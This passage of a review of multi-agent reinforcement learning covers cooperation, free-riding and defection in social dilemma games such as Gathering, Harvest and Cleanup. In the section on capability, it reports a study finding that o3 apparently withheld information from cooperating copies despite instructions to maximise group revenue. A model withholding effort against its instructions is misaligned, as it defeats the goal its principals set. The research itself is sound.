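The reciprocity threshold from the repeated donation game shows how much this matters. Suppose each player's probability of contributing rises in proportion to the share of the other players who contributed in the last round. Let ρ be the difference in this probability between everyone else having contributed and nobody else having done so. If agent 1 contributes in a share x of rounds and the others each contribute in a share y, then

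y = q + ρ [x + (k − 2)y]/(k − 1)

where q is the probability of contributing after nobody else did. Agent 1's own behaviour accounts for only 1/(k − 1) of what each of the others responds to. Solving for y and substituting it into agent 1's average payoff, (3/k)[x + (k − 1)y] − x, shows that contributing more raises this payoff only if

ρ > (k − 1)(k − 3)/(k² − 2k + 3)

The threshold is 0.27 for four players, 0.76 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. With discounting, γρ must exceed this threshold, so at γ = 0.9 even the strongest possible response is too weak in a group of more than 21. If the same agents played a separate donation game with each partner, they could retaliate only against those who defected, and the threshold without discounting would stay at 1/3 for any number of agents.

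### How large a group can sustain cooperation

Damage to a shared environment can deter defection without retaliation. Geng and colleagues extend their two-state game to a public goods game, which multiplies contributions by r_A in a healthy environment and by a lower factor, r_B, in a degraded one. A healthy environment degrades with a probability equal to the share of players who defect, and a degraded one recovers only if everyone contributes.

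Suppose everyone contributes in both states, and one agent considers defecting once in the healthy state. It keeps its unit but loses its own return of r_A/k, so it gains 1 − r_A/k. With one defector among k players, the environment degrades with probability 1/k. In that case the agent earns r_A − r_B less in the next round, after which the environment recovers. Contributing is better when the expected loss exceeds the gain:

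γ(r_A − r_B)/k > 1 − r_A/k, which simplifies to k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

With multipliers of 3 and 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35. In a group of four, a defector gains 0.25 but loses an expected 0.34, so the group can sustain full cooperation. In a group of five, the gain rises to 0.4 and the expected loss falls to 0.27, so it cannot. Raising γ would not help the larger group, because the limit approaches only 4.5 as γ approaches 1. Groups of three or fewer face no dilemma in the healthy state, so four is the only size at which the environment's response makes full cooperation sustainable in that state.

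The agents must also be willing to contribute in the degraded state, where a single defector always blocks recovery, however large the group is. A defector there loses γ(r_A − r_B), which is 1.35 in this example, and gains less than 1. In general, contributing in the degraded state is worthwhile at any group size if γ(r_A − r_B) ≥ 1.

Larger groups have a harsher option, which is to contribute only while the environment is healthy. Defection then risks permanent collapse, and the limit becomes

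k < r_A + γ(r_A − 1)/(1 − γ)

In the example, this allows groups of up to 20. But the strategy is as fragile as grim trigger. At a 5% accident rate, the healthy state lasts about 20 rounds on average. A group of four would then recover only when all four contributed by accident, which would happen about once in 160,000 rounds.

Geng and colleagues tested group size with 105 Q-learners that all started as defectors, using multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ = 0.999. With these values, the group-size limit for full cooperation is about 4.4. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. Groups of three were an easy case because contributing in the healthy state lowered an agent's immediate payoff by only 0.07. Meeting the group-size condition also does not determine whether learners will find cooperation, because mutual defection is an equilibrium whenever the group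 is larger than r_A.

### Experiments with more learners

Schmid and colleagues trained groups of 32, 64 and 128 independent Q-learners in a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a form of the N-player prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw what share of the group had cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation stayed low and unstable at all three sizes. These results don't show how cooperation changes with group size, since even in the smallest group a contributor got back only 0.06 of each unit contributed.

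The same agents cooperated more than 90% of the time once they could fine individuals. In each round, the program paired agents at random, and each could name an action to penalise. If its partner had taken that action, the partner paid the fine and the agent received it. In the group of 64, about 50 agents learned to contribute and penalise defection. The experiment supports the idea that large groups need a way to target defectors, but the fines also changed the payoffs, because they ranged from 20 to 300 while defecting saved an agent less than 1.

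Agents with small neural networks show a clearer effect of group size in Harvest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* trained independent PPO agents with separate networks on a fixed map, starting with one agent and adding one at a time, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage. All five runs kept good group returns with two to four agents, but returns collapsed with five to seven because the agents quickly ate every apple and none could grow back.

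The proposed explanation is dilution, meaning that each agent bears a smaller share of the cost of slower regrowth as more agents join. But adding agents to a fixed map also leaves fewer apples for each of them, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Seven agents that started together from single-agent policies also failed to reach cooperation, so adding agents gradually was not the cause.

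In Cleanup, apple growth and pollution scaled with the number of agents, and returns rose steadily up to seven agents. This could mean crowding mattered more than group size in Harvest, but the games differ in too many other ways to be sure. The Cleanup agents were not cooperating fully either, because returns rose further when they shared rewards.

Dilution can also be measured by the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest divided equally among the others, while all agents still prefer to cooperate. For a public goods game with multiplier r and k players, this level is r/k, so with r = 3 it falls from 0.75 in a group of four to 0.3 in a group of ten. The estimate for Harvest with seven agents is between 0.29 and 0.33, slightly above the level for a seven-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2.

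A third game in the same study, Externality Mushrooms, shows that larger groups can fail to learn to cooperate even when cooperation is in each agent's interest. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1, while eating a green one gives a reward of 2 split equally among all agents. Each mushroom eaten makes more of its colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. Five agents that trained together from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Agents that trained in gradually growing groups learned to eat more green ones and earned more. With two agents, a green mushroom immediately gives each of them 1, but with five it gives each only 0.4, and the remaining benefit arrives too late for the learners to connect it with eating the mushroom.

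Dilution can also weaken methods for encouraging cooperation. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents an update that accounted for the others' average outcome. As the group grew, each action affected this average less, and the agents fell further behind agents whose rewards included the others' true rewards.

### Large populations that play in pairs

A population can grow while each game still has only two players. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 selfish learners with memory-one strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1, S = 0). Each pair played about 10,000 rounds on average, then each learner took a small gradient step to raise its own payoff against that partner. When partners stayed the same, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When the program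 re-paired everyone at random before each step, the average fell at first and then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

Population size changed only whom a learner met. Each encounter still involved just two players, so a cooperator's partner received the whole benefit and retaliation affected only the player who had defected.

In fixed pairs, each pair's outcome depends on its own two starting strategies. A few pairs start with enough reciprocity to reach cooperation, but they don't influence the rest. In the mixed population, most learners first move towards always-defect, which causes the early fall in payoffs. But some stay close to tit-for-tat and meet many different partners, who have a reason to cooperate with them. These reciprocators also gain by becoming more forgiving, and cooperation then spreads through the population.

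Re-pairing needs a large and varied population to work reliably. McAvoy and colleagues found that it did not reliably produce cooperation within small subgroups and could not help if every learner started at always-defect. It also made results worse in a version of Battle of the Sexes, where fixed partners could settle on whose preference to follow but learners who kept changing partners could not coordinate consistently.

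The result also depends on how learners update. Wolfe and Plotkin's population of 2,500 learners with equal learning rates also played in pairs, but it ended at always-defect. Those learners all updated at once on their average payoff against the whole population, whereas McAvoy and colleagues' learners each responded to one random partner at a time. Wolfe and Plotkin suggest that estimating the gradient from a sample of opponents could add the kind of noise that allowed cooperation in their model.

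Sampling noise may not be the whole explanation. McAvoy and colleagues also derived an equation for an infinite population that uses only the average update for each strategy, and its numerical solution showed the same recovery. Different starting strategies may also contribute to the disagreement, but they cannot fully account for it, because McAvoy and colleagues report similar results from uniform starting points. Wolfe and Plotkin drew their starting strategies uniformly, while McAvoy and colleagues mainly used a distribution that favours probabilities near 0 and 1. For strategies that depend only on the partner's last move, about 4% of learners start with p above 0.9 and q below 0.1 under that distribution, compared with 1% under a uniform one.

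## Scarcity, network size and the difficulty of learning to defect

Defecting is as easy as cooperating in the donation game, but in a grid-world an agent may first have to learn to aim, chase or time its moves to defect. Until it can, it may look cooperative. Leibo and colleagues raised this problem in their 2017 study, which started research on sequential social dilemmas with deep networks.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

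In Gathering, the game from the opening section, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam to remove each other temporarily. Each apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The researchers varied this regrowth time and the length of the removal, and measured aggression by the firing rate.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and each wolf's reward is larger if both are there. Wolves learned to cooperate either by finding each other and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting nearby for the other. The measure of lone hunting is 2 minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so it runs from 0 (always together) to 1 (always alone).

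Each agent saw a window reaching 15 cells ahead and 10 to each side, and had its own deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units. If the layers were fully connected, the network had only about 34,000 parameters. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, γ was 0.99 by default, and the exploration rate ε fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.1. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million steps.

In payoff tables built from the trained policies, most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets any. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with some cases of Chicken and the stag hunt.

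### Scarce apples and long removals

Agents fired most when apples grew back slowly and hits removed a rival for a long time. These differences in firing rate appeared early in training, and any later changes were almost always increases.

A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.5 apples per step, two agents split whatever grows, and an attacker needs 5 steps to remove a rival and collects nothing during them. The table does not account for discounting or retaliation.

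| Apples growing per step | Each agent's share | Attacker's rate when alone | Removal time at which an attack breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 steps |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 15 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 45 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

Leibo and colleagues explain the peaceful behavior they saw at the highest abundance in the same way. Apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing from having the apples to itself.

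Later support for the scarcity result is indirect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, used Gathering and restated the finding, but produced cooperative and selfish agents by changing how much each agent valued the other's reward. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven small language models that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or the number of other agents. When capacity was scarce, reinforcement learning and mixing different models each made overload more likely. These agents could crowd a resource but could not attack one another, so the study supports only a broad link between scarcity and bad collective outcomes.

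Aggression also depends on how the beam works. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a variant of Gathering in which both agents could remove each other in the same step. They learned to keep each other out of play so effectively that neither collected anything until the researchers changed the rule.

### Patience, stored experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues then varied the agents instead of the environment.

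| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

The effect of γ in Gathering fits the earlier point that an attack is an investment. The effect in Wolfpack is harder to understand, and the paper does not explain it. Suppose a joint capture is worth twice as much as a lone one, and each hunt takes 20 steps before any waiting. A wolf with γ = 0.9 should wait up to 5 steps for its partner, and one with γ = 0.99 up to 16. A higher γ should therefore favour joint hunting. Perhaps it also made the values harder to learn, but the experiment does not test this.

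The agents trained on a store of recent experience, which held 100,000 steps by default and a million in the comparison. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of a rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, and that it gives the wolves in Wolfpack more chances to learn to hunt together.

Alternatively, a large store may slow learning. In a pricing game described in *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (2021), sellers with a store of 50,000 rounds undercut each other very slowly, while those with 500 soon reached the competitive price. Slower learning could explain the lower aggression in Gathering, where firing tended to rise during training. It explains Wolfpack less well, because the agents there have to learn to cooperate.

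Larger stores do not always help cooperation either. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that learning in QMIX, a team method, became less stable when the store grew from 5,000 to 20,000 episodes, partly because old experience went out of date. The larger store in the 2017 study held only about 1,000 episodes.

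No published study appears to have repeated the γ, replay and network-size comparisons in these two games, so all three results rest on one study of small deep Q-networks. Leibo and colleagues also don't say how many runs each curve averages.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Network size has opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack, a difference we would not predict from a payoff table alone because both games contain prisoner's dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent has to learn how to carry out a strategy while learning which one to choose. In Gathering, attacking is the harder skill because it requires aiming at a moving target, while collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, joint hunting is harder because it takes coordination, while a wolf hunting alone doesn't need to track its partner. A larger network makes the harder skill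 easier to learn, so it leads to more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack.

In the running example, lack of skill might look like cooperation. Suppose two agents have the same reward function, which gives no weight to their partners' payoffs. An attempt to defect gains the usual 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 in wasted time if it fails. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time loses 0.2 per attempt on average, so it learns to stop trying and gets no more practice. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time gains 0.2 per attempt on average and learns to defect.

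If defection is harder to learn than cooperation, more capable agents may defect more, even with the same incentives. Peaceful behaviour in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a more capable one would also be peaceful.

This account fits the results, but Leibo and colleagues inferred the difficulty of each skill from the game and the agents' behaviour instead of measuring it separately. A direct test would be to give small networks a ready-made aiming routine. If they then fired as often as large networks, they probably fired less before because they lacked the skill.

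Cooperating well in Gathering can also take skill. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for ten agents on a larger map. A simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29 apples per step for the whole group. The best programs averaged 4.59, and the peaceful ones divided the map into territories. When the models received only the average reward as feedback, some of their programs included elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. All ten agents ran the same program, so these results do not show what selfish learners would do, but they do show that a simple peaceful policy can fall far short of the best cooperation.

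### A stag hunt that agents fail to learn

Agents can fail to learn cooperation when it is the harder skill, even if the payoffs strongly favour it. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. Agents that reached the stag together got 25 each, an agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. Each agent could see the whole grid and had its own policy, trained by proximal policy optimisation.

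The game had eight versions. The agents and the stag each started in fixed or random places, and the stag moved either towards the nearest agent or at random. In three versions, all with a randomly moving stag, the agents almost always foraged. Their combined reward rarely exceeded 4, although hunting together would have earned them 50. Tuning the settings and extending training from 1,000 to 12,000 iterations did not help. In the other five versions, the agents hunted together often enough to earn much more.

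Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the safer but poorer equilibrium. But the amount of randomness does not predict the outcome very well, since agents failed when only the stag's movement was random but did better when its starting place was random too. A more specific explanation is that a stag that approaches the agents is easy to catch together, whereas both agents must reach a wandering stag at the same moment. Untrained agents would rarely do this by chance, so they would have few rewards to learn from.

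The paper also calls foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, but under its payoffs hunting is risk-dominant. By the usual test, which *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) explains, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. That product is 23 × 23 = 529 for hunting and 3 × 3 = 9 for foraging. Hunting is the better choice whenever the partner hunts more than about 12% of the time. In a single-round matrix game with these payoffs, two learners following exact gradients would end up hunting from about 97% of random starting points. The problem therefore lies in learning to hunt on the grid.

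Two further experiments support this. A single controller that moved both agents and received their combined reward failed in the same three versions, so selfishness cannot be the whole cause. Yasir and colleagues then trained independent agents for 500 iterations with no reward for plants and a small penalty for every step. When they restored the original rewards, the agents continued to hunt together often enough to earn far more than foragers. Independent agents were therefore able to cooperate but had not discovered how under the original rewards alone.

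In other stag hunts, the payoffs themselves make cooperation hard to reach. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied a matrix game that gives each agent 4 if both hunt and 1 if both forage, and gives 3 to an agent that forages while the other hunts. If the lone hunter loses 5, hunting is worthwhile only when the partner hunts more than 86% of the time. Their theorem shows that policy gradient from a random start then has at most about a 27% chance of finding the better equilibrium, or about 2% if the loss is 100. A grid-world reproduction in *AllenAct* (2020) shows a similar effect of risk. Agents learned to hunt together when the penalty for meeting the stag alone was 0.5, 1 or 2, but foraged when it was 3.

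### Whether more capable agents defect more

Later work on network size does not settle the question. In Weng and Lee's lattice, larger networks cooperated more when exploration was weak. Cooperating and defecting were each a single action there, so neither was harder to carry out. Extra capacity may instead help such agents represent their partners better. *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* describes players that use recurrent networks to predict each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players with small networks oversimplified the opponent and easily mistook it for one that always defects.

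Network size can also affect how much results vary. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports more consistent results with 128 units than with 64. Comparing two sizes therefore requires many runs to distinguish a change in average behaviour from a change in how much it varies.

Piche and colleagues found that language models, which are far larger networks, became greedy when trained on their own reward, so size alone does not prevent defection. But asking for every coin takes no special skill, so their games do not test whether a lack of skill kept smaller networks from defecting.

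Comparisons between existing models give mixed results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in public goods games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios and found no clear relationship between capability and collective welfare. These models also differ in training, so capability is only one possible reason for any difference.

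In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate inability to cooperate from unwillingness. They gave each of ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the researchers instructed all of them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini. Capability did not predict performance across the eight models tested.

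The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could request information and submit its work. When the program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them and submit tasks, o3 reached 15% of perfect play. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information.

The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its score fell to 17% when the program made the requests. The program asked every holder of every missing piece in each round, so the model may have struggled with the number of requests. Models also gained nothing by withholding in this game, so the study does not show that capable models defect more when defection benefits them. Its method could help test this in Gathering, where a program could handle the aiming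 while the agent decides whether to attack.

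## Free-riding in the Cleanup and Harvest games

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents receive a reward of 1 for every apple they collect, and the supply of apples depends on how the whole group behaves. A group can fail because defection gives each agent more apples, or because its members never discover how to cooperate. Changing the agents' rewards helps distinguish these causes.

### Rules and conflicts of interest

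In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, and the more waste there is in a separate river, the more slowly they grow. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the original five-agent version, in which new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40% of the river. No apples grow at that level, and every episode starts with slightly more waste than that.

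In Cleanup, agents remove waste with a short-range cleaning beam, so they have to leave the orchard to use it. Cleaning earns no reward, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) notes that an agent cannot harvest apples while it cleans. New apples go to whoever is in the orchard when they appear. In the seven-agent version that Guo and colleagues built for SocialJax, apples grow only if at least three agents clean.

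In Harvest, which has no river, another apple can grow where an agent has eaten one, but the chance depends on how many apples remain within a distance of 2. The table gives the chance per step and the average wait if the number of nearby apples stays the same.

| Apples nearby | Original version | SocialJax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% (20 steps) | 2.5% (40 steps) |
| 2 | 2% (50 steps) | 0.5% (200 steps) |
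| 1 | 0.5% (200 steps) | 0.1% (1,000 steps) |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Once agents have eaten every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends. Suppose a single apple is left in the middle of a SocialJax patch, with 12 empty places around it. An agent that eats it immediately gets a reward of 1. If the agent waits until a second apple grows, which takes about 84 steps on average, and then eats both, its discounted return at γ = 0.99 is about 1.08. An agent with the patch to itself therefore does slightly better by waiting, and better still by letting the patch recover further. But if seven agents are equally likely to get each apple, an agent's expected return from waiting is only about 0.15, because most of the benefit goes to the others.

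### How a Cleanup run collapses

The rules of Cleanup and the agents' updates suggest how a run fails, though published learning curves show the result more clearly than the steps leading to it.

At first, agents act at random, and some happen to fire the cleaning beam at the river. In the original game, they also fire a second beam that subtracts 50 from its target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it, so early returns can be negative. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents soon learned to stop fining each other.

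If the accidental cleaning removes enough waste, some apples grow. Agents in the orchard collect them, so their updates reinforce walking there and staying. Cleaning gets much less credit because the apples appear later and somewhere else.

Suppose the river has 100 tiles, 40 of them covered in waste, and one agent clears one tile per step. New waste appears on one tile every second step, so after 20 steps 30 tiles are still covered. If the agent then takes 20 steps to walk to the orchard, waste covers 40 tiles again when it arrives. Agents that stayed in the orchard have probably taken any apples that grew in the meantime. Even if the cleaner finds an apple 40 steps after it started cleaning, that apple has a direct weight of only about 0.09 in the update for its first cleaning action, using Guo and colleagues' settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

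In Cleanup, as more agents learn to stay in the orchard, waste builds up until apples stop growing. Every action then earns 0, and the agents' estimates of future reward also fall to 0. A policy-gradient update depends on the difference between actual and estimated reward, so the agents have nothing to learn from.

Random exploration could restart the process, but this is unlikely when several agents have to clean together. If each of seven agents cleans at random 10% of the time, three or more clean at once in only about 2.6% of steps, and they would have to keep cleaning long enough for apples to grow. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, groups of selfish agents ended with a return of zero.

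Selfish agents do better when one cleaner is enough. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents, and all 10 selfish runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other free-riding. In a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, a pair collected about 120 apples per episode, with roughly 100 going to the free-rider and 20 to the cleaner. The cleaner still did better than it would have if neither had cleaned, so the game resembles Chicken.

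How training starts may also affect the outcome. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, selfish agents kept collecting apples in Cleanup even in groups of seven. They had joined the game one at a time, and the first, playing alone, had to clean in order to eat.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity in Harvest

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, traced the whole course of learning in an early version of Harvest. Their agents were independent deep Q-learners. Each could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, with no fine for the target and no direct cost to the user. The researchers followed four measures:

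- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 if one of twelve agents collects everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. In a 1,000-step episode it is about 500 if they harvest at a steady rate throughout, and about 100 if they harvest steadily but run out of apples after 200 steps.
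- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are in play.

| Phase | Training episodes | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | Agents wander, eat the apples they come across and stop using the beam | Apples stay plentiful and efficiency is high |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Agents head for dense patches and harvest as fast as they can | No apples are left by about step 500, and efficiency collapses |
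| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Agents remove each other more and more often | Efficiency and sustainability recover while peace declines |

At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random, because each had become better at harvesting and together they had destroyed their supply. The two-agent groups in Wei and colleagues' version of Harvest showed a similar rise and fall, although that result comes from a single random seed.

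A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably on a smaller map, even though it also had to learn that eating too fast now means fewer apples later. Deep Q-learners could therefore learn restraint when they kept all of its benefits, which suggests that the tragedy of the commons was mainly a problem of incentives.

The recovery in the last phase came from the removal of agents rather than from restraint. Removed agents could not eat, so fewer were harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise attributes sustainability in Harvest to the exclusion of competitors.

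In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it harvested sustainably and collected more apples than they did. On maps with walls that made territories easier to defend, rewards became more unequal. The first agent to learn to defend a territory could take most of the apples for a long time. High efficiency in Harvest can therefore mean that a few agents have excluded the others.

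Exploration is unlikely to lead a group to restraint, because every agent near a patch has to hold back at the same time. In SocialJax, an eaten apple takes 40 steps to grow back on average, even with three other apples nearby. If an agent next to the patch holds back with probability 0.9 at each step, the chance that it does so for 40 steps in a row is about 1.5%, and the chance that two such agents both do is about 0.02%. An agent that holds back alone usually sees another agent take the apples, so it learns that restraint brings no reward.

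### The selfish baselines of 2018

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a policy-gradient method that collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Agents that learned only from their own apples and fines failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested A3C again with separate networks and compared it with other methods.

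| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Averse to unequal rewards (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Rewarded for influencing others, best version for each game | 392 | 1,073 |

Jaques and colleagues left some runs out of their Harvest figures, as Hughes and colleagues had done. In these runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group did very well because it had one fewer harvester. Including them could have made selfish learning look more successful than it was.

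Hughes and colleagues named two obstacles to cooperation. One is the collective action problem, since each agent gains by leaving others to clean the river in Cleanup or to limit their apple picking in Harvest. The other is temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

To study the second obstacle, the researchers trained agents that lose reward whenever they are ahead of the others. In Cleanup, two of the five agents then consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The penalty reaches a free-rider while it is eating, long before the river becomes too dirty. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared, so the timing of the signal matters. But the penalty also makes free-riding less attractive, so this test does not show how much selfish agents would gain from faster feedback alone.

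### Separating incentives from credit assignment

Guo and colleagues varied how much the agents' rewards depended on one another. They expressed this dependence as a ratio, the reward an agent gets when another agent eats an apple divided by the reward it gets when it eats one itself. At a ratio of 0, each agent is rewarded only for its own apples, and at 1, it is rewarded equally for all apples. At 0.5, each of the seven agents keeps a quarter of its own reward and gives an eighth to each of the other six. The table shows the group's average return, with standard deviations.

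| Ratio | Cleanup | Open Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 ± 0 | 67 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 | 70 ± 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 | 283 ± 42 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 | 393 ± 21 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 ± 90 | 420 ± 35 |

These numbers can't be compared with those from 2018, because the maps, group sizes and growth rates differ. In SocialJax, selfish agents failed in both games, whether or not they shared a network. Common reward removes the conflict of interest, and it raised returns in both games. But in Cleanup the agents did much better when they kept some individual incentive.

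The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up one apple and the others gain three in total. The table gives each gain in units of the agent's own apples. Its last column shows how much experience an agent needs to detect the benefit of picking an apple that nobody else would have taken, assuming that all seven agents' rewards fluctuate equally and independently.

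| Ratio | Gain from cleaning | Gain from taking an apple before another agent does | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1× |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.4× |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5× |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 4.4× |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 7× |

An agent has an incentive to clean once its gain from cleaning is positive, which in this example happens above a ratio of 1/3. Raising the ratio further makes credit assignment harder, because the other agents' successes and failures increasingly hide the effect of an agent's own actions. Under common reward, an agent also gains nothing by reaching an apple before another agent, so it has less reason to learn to collect apples quickly. In the real game, a ratio of 0.25 was enough for cooperation, which suggests that cleaning produces more than four apples for others for each apple the cleaner gives up.

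In open Harvest, by contrast, a ratio of 0.25 barely helped, and returns kept rising all the way to common reward. Any ratio below 1 leaves agents some reason to race each other for apples, which would explain these results. Racing strips the patches in Harvest but does no harm in Cleanup, where growth depends on the river. In two other versions of Harvest, with the apples in separate rooms, a ratio of 0.75 came within 5% of the best return. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder without such divisions, although the open version came within about 6%.

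The SocialJax results also show the excessive restraint mentioned in the opening section. In open Harvest, selfish agents left about one apple on the map, and common-reward agents left about 24. Agents trained to put other agents' rewards first left about 38 but collected only 255, compared with 420 under common reward.

The evidence that partial exchange is best in Cleanup is good but not conclusive. The results at ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 overlap considerably, so the exact optimum is uncertain. A ratio of 0.25 has a clearer advantage over common reward, since both results vary little. Agents that kept their own reward but were penalized when it was large relative to the others' average also did better than agents with a common reward, with a return of 1,410.

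Guo and colleagues suggest credit assignment as an explanation but do not test it separately. It could be tested by rewarding each agent with the difference between the group's return and the return the group would have had without that agent's action. This keeps the incentive of common reward and removes much of the noise. If these agents did as well as agents under partial exchange, credit assignment would probably be the main reason ordinary common reward does worse.

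### Lazy agents

Under common reward, an agent can receive a high reward while contributing little. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the lazy-agent problem and illustrate it with two football players who are both rewarded for every goal their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting and never gets the practice it needs. Unlike a free-rider under individual reward, which stays idle because working would reduce its own reward, a lazy agent stays idle because its clumsy early attempts to help reduce the reward of the whole team.

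Wei and colleagues' two-agent Cleanup runs show how this can limit a group. With common reward, all 10 runs again ended with a single cleaner. In the version with the unreliable beam, the common-reward pairs collected about 180 apples per episode, compared with 120 for selfish pairs. Agents that valued both the other's reward and equality collected about 310, and both agents cleaned in 9 of 10 runs. A better division of work was therefore possible, but the common-reward agents did not find it, even though they had no selfish reason to avoid it.

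Jaques and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in groups of five. Their agents did best when they gave each of the others' rewards a weight of 0.85. But no Cleanup run with a group return above 20 gave every agent a positive return. Some of the agents without apples may have been cleaning full-time rather than idling. Researchers cannot tell a dedicated cleaner from an idle agent using only the group's return and the equality of rewards, so they also need to measure who cleans.

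Sharing rewards can also make cleaning easier to learn. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, built a simple game in which visiting one place earns nothing but makes a reward available at another. A lone Q-learner earned only 25% of the best possible return, purely because of poor credit assignment, since it had nobody to free-ride on. Two agents that shared their rewards reached 67%. When one of them visited the first place, its teammate was often collecting at the second, so the visit brought a reward straight away.

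That benefit shrinks as the team grows. Radke and colleagues prove that an agent with more teammates is more likely to receive some reward while it does the unrewarded work, but that in very large teams one agent's actions barely change the shared reward. In their Cleanup runs, where the whole group shared its rewards, reward per agent was highest with two or four agents. Half of the agents cleaned and half picked apples. With four agents, the two cleaners worked on different parts of the river. With six, two of the three cleaners mostly cleaned the same part, which points to poor coordination. Crowding in the orchard may also explain some of the fall in reward per agent.

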